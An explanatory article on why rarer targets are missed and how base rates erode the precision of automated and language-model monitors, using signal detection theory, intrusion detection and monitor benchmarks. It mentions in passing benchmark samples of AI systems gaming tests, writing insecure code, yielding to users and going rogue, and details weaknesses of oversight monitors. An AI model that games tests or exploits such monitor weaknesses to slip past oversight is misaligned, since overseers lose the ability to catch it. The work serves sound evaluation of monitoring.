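# How automated and AI monitors detect rare events when the events become rarer

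## What rarity does to human searchers, and how detection is measured

The prevalence effect is the tendency of people searching for targets to miss a larger share of them when they are rarer. Psychologists have studied it mostly with airport baggage screening and medical image reading in mind. In both, real targets make up well under 1% of cases, and a miss can be fatal.

Machines now do much of this work. A monitor is a program, such as a classifier or a language model, that reads payments, scans, messages or the actions of another AI system and flags the few that look suspect. People miss more targets as targets become rarer, and monitors may do so too, even though they don't tire. Psychologists found that people miss more mainly because they change how much evidence they demand before they say "yes", and a program's cut-off can be in the wrong place just as easily as a person's.

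### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Take 1,000 cases, 100 of which really are positive (a weapon in the bag, say, or a fraudulent payment). The prevalence, or base rate (π), is then 10%. Suppose that a monitor reads them all and flags 170:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| True negatives | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

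Recall is the share of actual positives that the monitor flags, here 80%, and the miss rate is the other 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of actual negatives that it flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actual positives, here 80 out of 170, or about 47%. The percentage of correct verdicts is 89%, but this measure is nearly useless for rare targets because a monitor that never flagged anything would score 90%.

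Signal detection theory adds two quantities to these. It assumes that every case leaves the judge, human or machine, with some amount of evidence. Positives yield more of it on average than negatives do, but the two bell curves overlap, so the judge has to draw a line somewhere and call everything above it positive. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between them; a judge with a positive c leans towards "no". In an automated monitor the line is the threshold, the score above which it flags a case. With z for the function that turns a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve,

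$$d' = z(\text{recall}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{recall}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\,].$$

For the table, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 2.12 and c is 0.22.

Both d′ and c are needed because a miss rate alone is ambiguous. If recall drops from 80% to 51% while the false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 1.8%, d′ is still 2.12 and only the line has moved, to a c of about 1.04, so moving it back fixes the problem. If the false-alarm rate is still 10%, d′ has fallen to 1.31. The judge has then become worse at telling positives from negatives, which moving the line does not fix.

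### Evidence plus prior odds

How much a piece of evidence x should persuade anyone depends on how common positives were to begin with. Bayes' rule gives the relation, and in logarithms it is a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{positive}\mid x)}{P(\text{negative}\mid x)} \;=\; \log\frac{p(x\mid \text{positive})}{p(x\mid \text{negative})} \;+\; \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The left side is the posterior log-odds, which represents what one should believe after seeing the evidence. The first term on the right is the log likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often positives produce that evidence than negatives do. Prevalence enters the equation only through the last term, the prior log-odds.

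The monitor in the table flags 80% of positives and 10% of negatives, so a flag is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, whose natural logarithm is 2.08. At a prevalence of 10%, the prior log-odds are −2.20. Adding 2.08 gives −0.12, which corresponds to a probability of 47%, the precision in the table. If positives become ten times rarer and the monitor doesn't change, the prior log-odds fall to −4.60 and the sum to −2.52, so the probability that a flagged case is positive falls to 7.5%.

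The identity also implies that a judge who wants to make as few errors as possible, counting misses and false alarms as equally bad, should say "positive" only when the posterior log-odds are above zero. That requires a likelihood ratio above 1 when half the cases are positive, above 9 at 10% and above 99 at 1%. For a judge with a d′ of 2.12 and bell curves of equal width, recall at the best threshold is 86% at a prevalence of 50%, 51% at 10% and only 14% at 1%. A judge who misses most of the rare targets may therefore be minimizing total errors, so a rise in misses is not by itself a sign that something has gone wrong. In real screening, a miss counts as much worse than a false alarm, so the best threshold is lower than the one that minimizes total errors.

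### Rare targets and missed targets

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) is the standard demonstration that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Twelve observers looked for a tool in cluttered displays of overlapping, half-transparent grey photographs on a noisy background, and received feedback on their answers. Each did 200 trials with a tool in 50% of displays, 200 with a tool in 10%, and 2,000 with a tool in 1%. They missed 7% of the tools at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10%, and 30% at 1%. Each observer saw only about 20 tools at 1% prevalence, the same number as at 10%, so the 30% figure is based on about 240 target trials. That is a modest number, but luck is unlikely to explain a fourfold rise. The observers also answered "absent" much faster when tools were rare.

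Searchers may miss more targets when targets are rare because they require more evidence before reporting one, or because they become worse at seeing them. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. According to *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), misses rose considerably when the share of bags containing weapons fell from 50% to 2%, mainly because searchers adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a weapon. False alarms fell, as they must when the criterion becomes stricter.

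Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, gradually varied target prevalence from 100% to zero and back. The observers' criterion followed the prevalence with some lag, and so did the time they took to say "absent". Their d′ did not vary with prevalence. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that rarity affects both the evidence a person requires before accepting an item as the target and the quitting threshold, which governs how long the person searches before giving up. The quitting threshold has no obvious counterpart in a classifier that processes every case in full.

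Some psychologists objected early on that the misses might be mistaken key presses. A person who has pressed "no" a hundred times in a row presses it again, notices the gun a moment too late, and would correct the answer if the experiment allowed it. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) tested this and several other doubts in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*. Licensed drivers watched dashboard camera clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether they saw a hazard, such as a braking car or an animal on the road. They missed more than twice the share of hazards when 4% of clips contained one as when half did. The gap persisted when participants could correct each answer and when they were told about the effect in advance, and it grew as hazards became rarer still, down to 1% of clips.

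Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested expert mammographers in a working clinic. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, HealthManagement.org's report on the study. The clinic and the test session differed in more than prevalence, though, and readers who know they are in a study may look harder.

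Evidence on targets that appear less than 1% of the time is scarce, because a laboratory needs thousands of trials to include even a handful of them. A smartphone game in which players screen luggage provided millions of trials. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that 30 of the game's 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these only 27% of the time, against 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The particular kinds of item were rare, though illegal items as a whole could be fairly common. This makes the finding more worrying for anyone monitoring for a broad class of problems, since some kinds of problem will always be much rarer than the class as a whole.

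*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete analysis so far, pooling 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared medium prevalence (40 to 60%) with low prevalence (1 to 30%, mostly 2 to 5%). The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). The difference in d′ was 0.13, and its interval included zero (−0.11 to 0.37). The criterion shifted more when the gap in prevalence was wider, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

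The figure of 1.80 is probably too high. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which often means weak results stayed unpublished. Caruso and colleagues were also able to get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. The direction of the shift still seems reliable, because the range they predict for a new study of the same kind, which allows for differences between experiments, lies entirely on the side of a stricter criterion.

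### When blue dots become rare

In a different kind of task, people do the reverse. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 participants 1,000 dots each, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For the first 200 trials, half the dots came from the blue side of the range. For some participants, the share of blue dots then declined to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Participants who saw a steady mix judged the last dots as they had judged the first.

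Levari and colleagues tried several ways to make the effect disappear. They told people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, paid some of them for consistency, and made the drop sudden instead of gradual. The boundary still moved every time. When they made blue dots more common, it moved the other way, and people called fewer dots blue.

The effect also appeared when people judged 800 computer-generated faces. Participants for whom threatening faces became rare began to see milder faces as threatening. In the last study, people played members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became scarce, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Levari and colleagues call this widening of a category as its members become rarer "prevalence-induced concept change". It matters for automated monitors too, if only because people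 label many of the examples from which monitors learn.

In signal detection terms, making targets rarer raised the criterion of people searching baggage in one laboratory and lowered the criterion of people judging dots in another.

### What feedback does

Levari and Wolfe, whose results seemed to contradict each other, both worked with Lyu on the experiment that went furthest towards reconciling those results. Lyu and colleagues noticed that the search studies usually told people after each trial whether they had been right, while the dot studies did not. So they ran the dot task both ways. Each of the 51 observers whose data they analysed did 600 trials with feedback and 600 without, in one order or the other. In each block, the share of dots from the blue half was 50% for the first 200 trials, then dropped without warning to 10%.

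With feedback, the observers called fewer dots blue across the whole range of colours once blue was rare, which is the classic prevalence effect. Without feedback, they called more dots blue, as Levari's participants had. d′ stayed much the same in both conditions, while the criterion moved in opposite directions.

Lyu and colleagues explain this by two things a person can keep count of, their own answers and their errors. If the monitor in the table above keeps its recall of 80% and its false-alarm rate of 10% while the prevalence falls from 50% to 10%, its share of "yes" answers drops from 45% to 17%, and false alarms go from a third of its errors to more than four fifths. Someone who can only watch their own answers may take the drop as a sign that they have become too strict, and start saying "yes" more readily. Someone who hears about each error will notice mostly false alarms, and say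 "yes" less readily. Neither person has to know the prevalence to react this way, and both are trying to correct a fault even though their recall and false-alarm rate haven't changed.

A second experiment, using shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, only partly repeated these results. Feedback again made people stricter, whichever block came first, but the widening appeared only in people who started with the block without feedback. Those who came to that block straight from the low-prevalence trials with feedback stayed strict, apparently because they had already learned that targets were rare. d′ also fell slightly in some conditions, in one case from 2.59 to 2.33. When feedback had taught people that targets were rare, they sometimes said "no" even to the clearest examples, which a shift in how they treated ambiguous cases would not explain. Lyu and colleagues suspect haste, since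 people answered faster at low prevalence.

Later work supports the claim about strictness more than the claim about widening. In the pooled data of Caruso and colleagues, feedback after every trial was associated with a clearly larger shift towards strictness. The prevalence effect in the road-hazard clips also depended on such feedback. But Caruso and colleagues also review recent search tasks, one with hazards and another with cancerous blood cells, in which removing the feedback eliminated the strict shift but did not reliably produce a loose one. Concept widening may therefore occur mainly in tasks where people sort single items along a continuum with no fixed boundary. Many monitors do a similar task. For example, a program that reads one message at a time and decides whether it is "suspicious" has a less clearly defined target than a person looking for a gun in a suitcase.

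The mammographers don't quite fit this pattern, because they don't learn right away in the clinic whether a verdict was right, yet they missed more cancers there than in the test session. Perhaps they didn't need feedback because years of practice had already taught them the base rate. Experiments that manipulate expectations are consistent with this. After a short burst of frequent targets with feedback, searchers stay more willing to say "yes" when targets become rare again. If this explanation is right, feedback matters mostly because it teaches people how rare the target is.

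### The two signatures in a machine

A monitor can be tested for both effects with a fixed set of cases whose answers are known, including borderline ones. The monitor judges the set twice, once after positives have been common and once after they have been rare, either in its training data or in the cases it has just read. If its criterion has become stricter, recall and the false-alarm rate both fall while d′ stays about the same. If its concept of a positive has widened, both rates rise, and the new flags are concentrated among the borderline negatives. If neither rate changes, the monitor has neither problem, but the precision of its flags will still fall as positives become rarer.

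Albrecht and Spektor (2025) ran a small trial of this kind in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*. They trained a simple recurrent network, a program that reads items in sequence and retains some memory of earlier ones, on a stream in which one category became rare halfway through. On a test stream with the same imbalance, the network recognised only 61% of the rare category and practically all of the common one, so the rare category had not widened. The network had learned from correct labels, which is about the closest a program comes to getting feedback on every trial, so the direction of the result agrees with what Lyu and colleagues saw in people. However, the network had only one hidden unit, making it far simpler than a language model.

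## The view that only precision changes

On the simplest view, a monitor has no prevalence effect. A classifier that has finished training, uses a fixed threshold and scores one case at a time gives a payment the same score whether the last thousand payments included five hundred frauds or none, because those payments are not part of its input. Recall is an average over the positives alone, and the false-alarm rate is an average over the negatives alone. Making positives rarer changes how many cases go into each average, but not how the classifier treats any of them, so both rates stay the same, as do d′ and the criterion. Lyu and colleagues attributed the shifts in people to the counts they keep of their own answers and errors, which a frozen classifier does not keep.

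This view is derived from probability rather than experiment, so it can fail only if one of its premises fails. The monitor's weights and threshold must stay fixed. The monitor must also judge each case alone, which a language model reading many cases in one conversation does not do. Finally, the positives must look like the old positives and the negatives like the old negatives, even as positives become rarer, a condition statisticians call label shift. If all these premises hold, rarity changes only the share of flagged cases that are true positives.

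### From error rates to precision

Suppose that a monitor reads N cases, of which πN are positive. It correctly flags πN × recall of them. It also flags (1 − π)N × false-alarm rate of the negatives. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

A monitor with a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 would count as good in most fields. Out of a million cases, it produces the following:

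| Prevalence | Positives | Correct flags | False flags | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 10 | 0.9% |

The monitor misses one positive in ten on every line. The number of false flags hardly changes, because nearly all the cases were already negative. Reviewers therefore still have to check about 10,000 false flags however rare the positives become, and they find fewer and fewer real ones among them. A flag from this monitor has a likelihood ratio of 90, so flags are more often wrong than right once prevalence drops below about 1.1%.

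At low prevalence, the false-alarm rate matters far more than recall because it has much more room to improve. When positives are rare, precision is roughly prevalence × recall / false-alarm rate, so doubling recall would help about as much as halving the false-alarm rate. But a recall of 0.90 can only rise to 1.00, which at a prevalence of 0.1% lifts precision from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead lifts precision to 47%.

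The same asymmetry distorts counts. Using the share of flagged cases to estimate prevalence would give 1.09% when the true figure is 0.1%, about eleven times too high. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), on the use of language models to label online content, derives this upward bias for the general case and concludes that the false-alarm rate accounts for most of the error when violations are rare. It adds that experts who checked the false flags typically found material close to the policy line rather than innocuous content, so a false flag may still be useful to a reviewer.

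### Axelsson's intrusion alarms

The argument became well known in computer security, where intrusion detection systems search activity logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson (1999) claimed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that these systems were limited by their false-alarm rate rather than by their ability to recognise attacks. He published a fuller version a year later in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy means judging how likely something is from the evidence alone, without considering how common it was beforehand.

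Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. The site writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. He grouped the records into events of ten, so two in every 100,000 events are intrusions and π is 0.002%. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. With the same false-alarm rate and a recall of 70%, which he thought more realistic, 58% of alarms are real. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, a precision of 2%.

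He also asked how many false alarms a security officer would put up with. Nobody had tested this for intrusion alarms, so he turned to research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. It suggested that most people would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. He noted that burglars had long known the best time to get past an ordinary alarm system is during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

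Axelsson compared his requirement with published test results and found that the detectors that flagged any unusual behaviour had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some others, including the best of those that looked for known attack patterns, came close to his requirement. He doubted these results because the designers may have trained their systems on background traffic very like the test traffic.

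The prevalence in his example is an assumption, as he admitted, and so is the choice to count ten log records as one case. Changing the unit to raise the prevalence helps less than one might hope, because the false-alarm rate rises too. If the detector gave one verdict per user per day, two intrusions among two dozen users would make a prevalence of about 8%. But one false alarm a day, equal to 1 in 100,000 events, would then be a false-alarm rate of more than 4%, and roughly two thirds of the alarms would still be real.

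His argument does not settle what to do with an alarm that is probably false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats this as a question of cost, since acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for responding to alarms.

### Language models as monitors

In recent tests, language models had error rates far above Axelsson's requirement. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 models could detect misbehaviour in 3,010 answers and work logs produced by AI systems, including insecure code, giving in to a user's wrong suggestion and gaming a test. Every misbehaving sample had a benign counterpart on the same task, so the prevalence was 50%. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the miss rate and the false-alarm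 rate was −0.54).

Yang and colleagues give exact rates for four of the models, asked for a plain yes-or-no verdict. The precision figures below are arithmetic from those rates, not measurements:

| Monitor | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 50% | at 1% | at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 67% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 67% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 70% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
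| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 64% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

In the balanced test, about two in three flags were correct. At a prevalence of 1%, about one in fifty would be. GPT-4o-mini misses twice as many cases as DeepSeek-V3, but their precision is nearly the same because GPT-4o-mini has a lower false-alarm rate. When Yang and colleagues had the models quote evidence for each flag, Gemini's miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%. At 1% prevalence, that would cut precision from 2.3% to 1.6%. A prompt that reduces misses may therefore also reduce precision.

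Monitors would probably do better in ordinary use than these figures suggest, and stronger models are now available. The benign samples were matched to misbehaving ones, and many came from prompts designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, so they are harder to recognize as benign than routine traffic. False-alarm rates depend heavily on which benign samples a monitor is given. Fine-tuning can also lower these rates, at least for a narrow target. A version of Qwen3-8B that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code missed 0.3% of such code and had a false-alarm rate of 2.9%, which implies a precision of 26% at a prevalence of 1%. However, the same model missed 90% of the cases in which code gamed its test.

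Other benchmark developers now do the conversion themselves. *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for AI agents that go rogue, reports that a language-model judge had a recall of 95.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. At the test's prevalence of 8.1%, 60% of the judge's alerts are correct; at a prevalence of 1%, the formula gives 15%. A guard that matched fixed patterns had a recall of 86% but also flagged 78% of the harmless cases. Its precision was 8.9%, only slightly above the prevalence, so an alert was very weak evidence that a case was harmful.

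*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests how well monitors predict, from the harmless-looking first steps of a plan, whether it will end in an unethical act. It reports precision at an assumed prevalence of 8%, roughly the share of users' queries that are malicious. The paper acknowledges that this is only a stand-in for how often models misbehave. None of the seven monitors it compares both caught at least 75% of the unethical plans and reached a precision of at least 70%. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% but missed 31% of the unethical plans. That perfect precision doesn't carry over to much rarer events. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.2% could easily raise no false alarms in several hundred ethical plans, but at a prevalence of 0.1%, that rate would lower GPT-5.4's precision to about 26%.

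All these conversions assume that the error rates measured in the test will stay the same in use. Some measurements at low prevalence exist. For example, *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a precision of 7.6% for one detector at a 2% attack rate.

### Measures that move and measures that don't

Anything computed within the positives alone or within the negatives alone is independent of prevalence. That covers recall and the false-alarm rate, and whatever is built from those two, such as d′. It also covers the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Measures that mix the two groups do move. Precision is one. Another is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The monitor from the worked example, with its recall of 0.90 and false-alarm rate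 of 0.01, would score as follows:

| Measure | π = 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Precision | 91% | 48% | 8% | 0.9% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy | 98.1% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy of never flagging | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of negatives that the monitor clears. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing between judges, by which they mean the classifiers, usually language models, that developers use to count how often other models misbehave. If a model's true rate of violations is x, a judge will report

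$$y = \text{recall}\cdot x + \text{false-alarm rate}\cdot(1-x).$$

When two models' true rates differ by Δx, the rates the judge reports therefore differ by (recall − false-alarm rate) × Δx. The factor in brackets is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, and balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2. A judge with a J of 0.5 shows half of every real difference between models, whatever the prevalence. In a simulation of 100,000 choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked models best 75% of the time, compared with 68% for plain accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulated judges' error rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, unlike those of real judges, so the size of the advantage may be different in practice.

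This is a good argument about comparing models, but it doesn't apply to someone who has to act on individual flags. In one of the paper's examples, a set of 1,000 responses with 8.3% violations, Judge A had a recall of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 15%, while Judge B had 57% and 8%. A had the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 against 0.75, but only 32% of its flags were right, against 41% of B's. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the formula gives both a precision below 1%. Collot and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that a judge with higher balanced accuracy may have lower precision.

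The two purposes conflict because J is the difference between recall and the false-alarm rate, while precision depends on their ratio. A monitor that catches half the positives and flags 1 in 10,000 negatives has a balanced accuracy of 75%, well below the 94.5% in the table. But at a prevalence of 0.1%, 83% of its flags would be right, compared with 8% for the table's monitor.

Since the ratio does not involve prevalence, a change in prevalence alone cannot change how monitors rank by precision. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of tools that look for invented references in scientific papers, the ranking of the tools hardly changed across base rates from 1% to 5%. But at 2%, the rate that the paper considers realistic for a conference, only about 16% of the flags from the best independently built tool were correct.

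### A second check

The usual remedy for low precision is to check the flagged cases again and act only on those flagged both times. Suppose the second check also has a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, and its errors are independent of the first check's. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the first check flags 900 positives and 9,990 negatives out of a million cases. The second check flags 810 of those positives and about 100 of those negatives. Precision rises from 8% to 89%, while recall falls from 90% to 81%. The second check runs on only about 1.1% of the cases, so it can be slow and expensive.

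Raising the first monitor's threshold until its false-alarm rate fell to the same 1 in 10,000 would reduce its recall to about 46%, assuming its scores for events and non-events follow bell curves of equal width. An independent second check preserves more recall because it adds new evidence.

Real checks are rarely independent. Two language models that read the same text have often learned from much the same data, and they tend to wrongly flag the same innocent cases. If the second check wrongly confirms 30% of the first one's false flags rather than 1%, about 3,000 of them remain, and precision is 21% instead of 89%. Evaluators therefore need to measure the second check's false-alarm rate on negatives that the first has already flagged, because its rate on ordinary negatives may be far lower.

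*HALLMARK* gives a clear example of shared error. Eight of the language models tested as reference checkers wrongly flagged between 60% and 89% of genuine papers published in 2024 and 2025, apparently because the papers were newer than most of the models' training data. Running two such models in series would still flag many of the same genuine papers. Their misses also overlap, because nearly all the models had the most trouble with real papers whose authors had been swapped or whose titles were slightly wrong.

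In a more promising design from the same work, a purpose-built program settles the references it can and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model that can search databases. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the second stage, and with every reference that neither stage could settle counted as invented, the two stages together caught 99% of the invented references at a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. That would give a precision of about 35% at a prevalence of 2%. The program's developers designed it alongside the benchmark, so the paper presents these results as an upper bound.

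The second check is often a person, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rarer. The first monitor reduces this problem by raising the share of positives that the reviewer sees from 0.1% to 8%. But at a prevalence of 0.01%, fewer than 1% of the flagged cases are real, which is about the rarity at which Wolfe and colleagues' observers missed 30% of their targets. The system as a whole could therefore miss more events even if the monitor's recall does not change.

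## The view that learned monitors acquire a prevalence effect of their own

A frozen classifier scores a payment the same way however rare fraud becomes. The view that learned monitors acquire a prevalence effect of their own holds that the effect arises during training, when a classifier that learns from rare positives also learns that they are rare, and then requires more evidence before it flags a case. The effect can also arise when people miss rare positives while labelling the training data, or when the classifier is retrained repeatedly as positives become scarcer.

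### A prior learned from rare examples

Most classifiers output a probability that a case is positive. Training adjusts the weights to fit these probabilities to the labels, so if 1% of the training cases are positive, the probabilities must average about 1%. A well-trained classifier therefore approximately follows Bayes' rule, with the training prevalence as its prior. The default cut-off, a probability of 0.5, then roughly minimizes total errors at that prevalence.

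Suppose that a monitor's evidence x follows a bell curve centred on 0 for negatives and an equally wide one centred on 2 for positives, so that d′ is 2. The log likelihood ratio is then 2x − 2, and the monitor's probability reaches 0.5 at

$$x^{*} = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi},$$

where π is the prevalence in training. Recall is the share of the positive curve above x*, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the negative curve above it. The table compares three such monitors, trained at different prevalences and then used on the same 10,000 cases, of which 100 are positive:

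| Prevalence in training | Cut-off x* | Criterion c | Recall | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 84% | 15.9% | 84 | 1,571 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 46 | 177 |
| 1% | 3.30 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 10 | 5 |

All three monitors are equally good at telling positives from negatives. The one trained at 1% prevalence misses nine in ten positives only because training set its decision threshold so high. It still makes the fewest total errors, 95 compared with 231 and 1,587 for the other two.

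The probabilities shift in the same way. The monitor trained at 50% prevalence gives a typical positive (x = 2) a probability of 88%, the one trained at 10% gives it 45%, and the one trained at 1% gives it 7%.

The effect appears in TabPFN-2.5, a current model that classifies rows of a table from a set of labelled examples, without any change to its weights. In *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026) report that on one dataset, with 25 examples of which about 10% were positive, the model missed roughly 80% of positives at a cut-off of 0.5. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1, the prevalence among the examples, largely corrected this. A cut-off equal to the training prevalence flags every case with a likelihood ratio above 1, as a monitor trained on balanced data would at a cut-off of 0.5.

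McDowell and colleagues measured accuracy on whichever class the model handled worse, across 11 datasets, with positives making up 5% to 30% of the examples. This accuracy averaged 45% at the default cut-off and 73% at the lowered one. They describe the model at the default cut-off as biased towards the majority class, but positives always made up half of their test cases, so even a model perfectly calibrated to its examples would have looked biased.

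Their results also complicate the claim that rarity moves only the cut-off. The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, fell considerably when positives were rare. Ten per cent of 25 examples is two or three positives, too few for a model to learn much about the category, so rarity in training can lower d′ as well. Mor (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, adds that standard methods are particularly sensitive to imbalance when a model is large enough to fit its training data perfectly.

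Results from image recognition are more encouraging. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019) separated the part of a network that extracts features from the classifier that uses them to assign a category. Networks trained on the natural, unequal mix of categories learned good features, and adjusting only the classifier was enough for strong results on rare categories. This parallels the finding that rarity changes people's criterion but leaves their d′ mostly unchanged.

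*TWGuard* (2026) directly compares two versions of a language model used as a safety monitor for Taiwanese users. One was trained on data with the natural 7.2% share of unsafe content, and the other on balanced data. The version trained at the natural rate had fewer false alarms and slightly lower recall, as a stricter criterion would produce. But it also had higher precision at most levels of recall, so the two versions differed in more than their criterion.

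### How far the likeness to people goes

People also learn how rare targets are when they are told the right answers, and some then behave much like a frozen classifier. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked novices to identify blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. Twelve of the novices first worked with feedback while the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20%, and they became stricter about calling a cell a blast. The feedback then stopped and the share went back up to 50%. Their criterion stayed strict, at 0.89, with no reliable change over the 120 trials at 50%. When blasts became rare again, it was 0.91.

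*How one block of trials influences the next* reports the same carry-over in a large online sample of people judging skin lesions. A block of rare targets with feedback made participants stricter in the next block.

During use, a person's criterion can shift again as soon as feedback returns, and in some tasks, such as the one with blue dots, it shifts without any feedback. A classifier, however, keeps the prior it learned in training until someone retrains it or, with a model like TabPFN, changes the labelled examples. The monitor trained at 10% prevalence therefore still catches 46% of positives when they fall to 1% of cases, or to one in a million, and the one trained at 1% still misses 90% of them if fraud suddenly becomes common.

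This makes the prevalence effect easier to detect in a machine than in people. Testing airport screeners on bags half of which contain weapons doesn't show how they behave at low prevalence, because the test itself changes their criterion, but a balanced test set does reveal the low recall of a frozen classifier that judges each case alone. Overall accuracy at the natural prevalence would hide that low recall, as *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring* (2026) warns for monitors that read telemetry from drones and similar machines.

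### Labels from people who miss rare cases

If the people who label a classifier's training data have a prevalence effect, they will label some rare positives as negatives. Suppose 20% of the cases are positive and the labellers miss 28% of them without raising any false alarms. Only about 14% of the training cases then have a positive label, so the classifier learns from mislabelled examples and also learns a prior that is too low.

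Developers usually hope to cancel such errors by having several people label each case. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into blasts and non-blasts. The students knew the share of blasts in each block but got no feedback. When 10% of the cells were blasts, the average student missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If most labellers miss a positive, adding labellers makes the majority vote more likely to miss it too.

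Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prize money by labelling medical images. Two thirds of the images came from a set that the platform treated as unlabelled. In every condition, 20% of these images showed blasts. The other third had known answers, which participants saw after responding. Blasts made up either 20% or 50% of these feedback images, depending on the condition. Participants either answered yes or no, or set a probability with a slider. The platform divided its users at random among the four combinations, and 290 people took part.

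When blasts made up 20% of the feedback images, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the unlabelled set and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. When blasts made up 50%, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer. The unlabelled cells were equally hard in both conditions. But the balanced feedback also raised the share of blasts among all the images participants saw from 20% to 30%, so some of the change may come from seeing more blasts rather than from the feedback on them.

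Asking for probabilities reduced misses mainly when the researchers pooled answers. In the 20% condition, labels pooled from nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts, while averages of nine probabilities missed far fewer. Averaging preserves the difference between "probably not" and "certainly not", which a yes-or-no vote discards.

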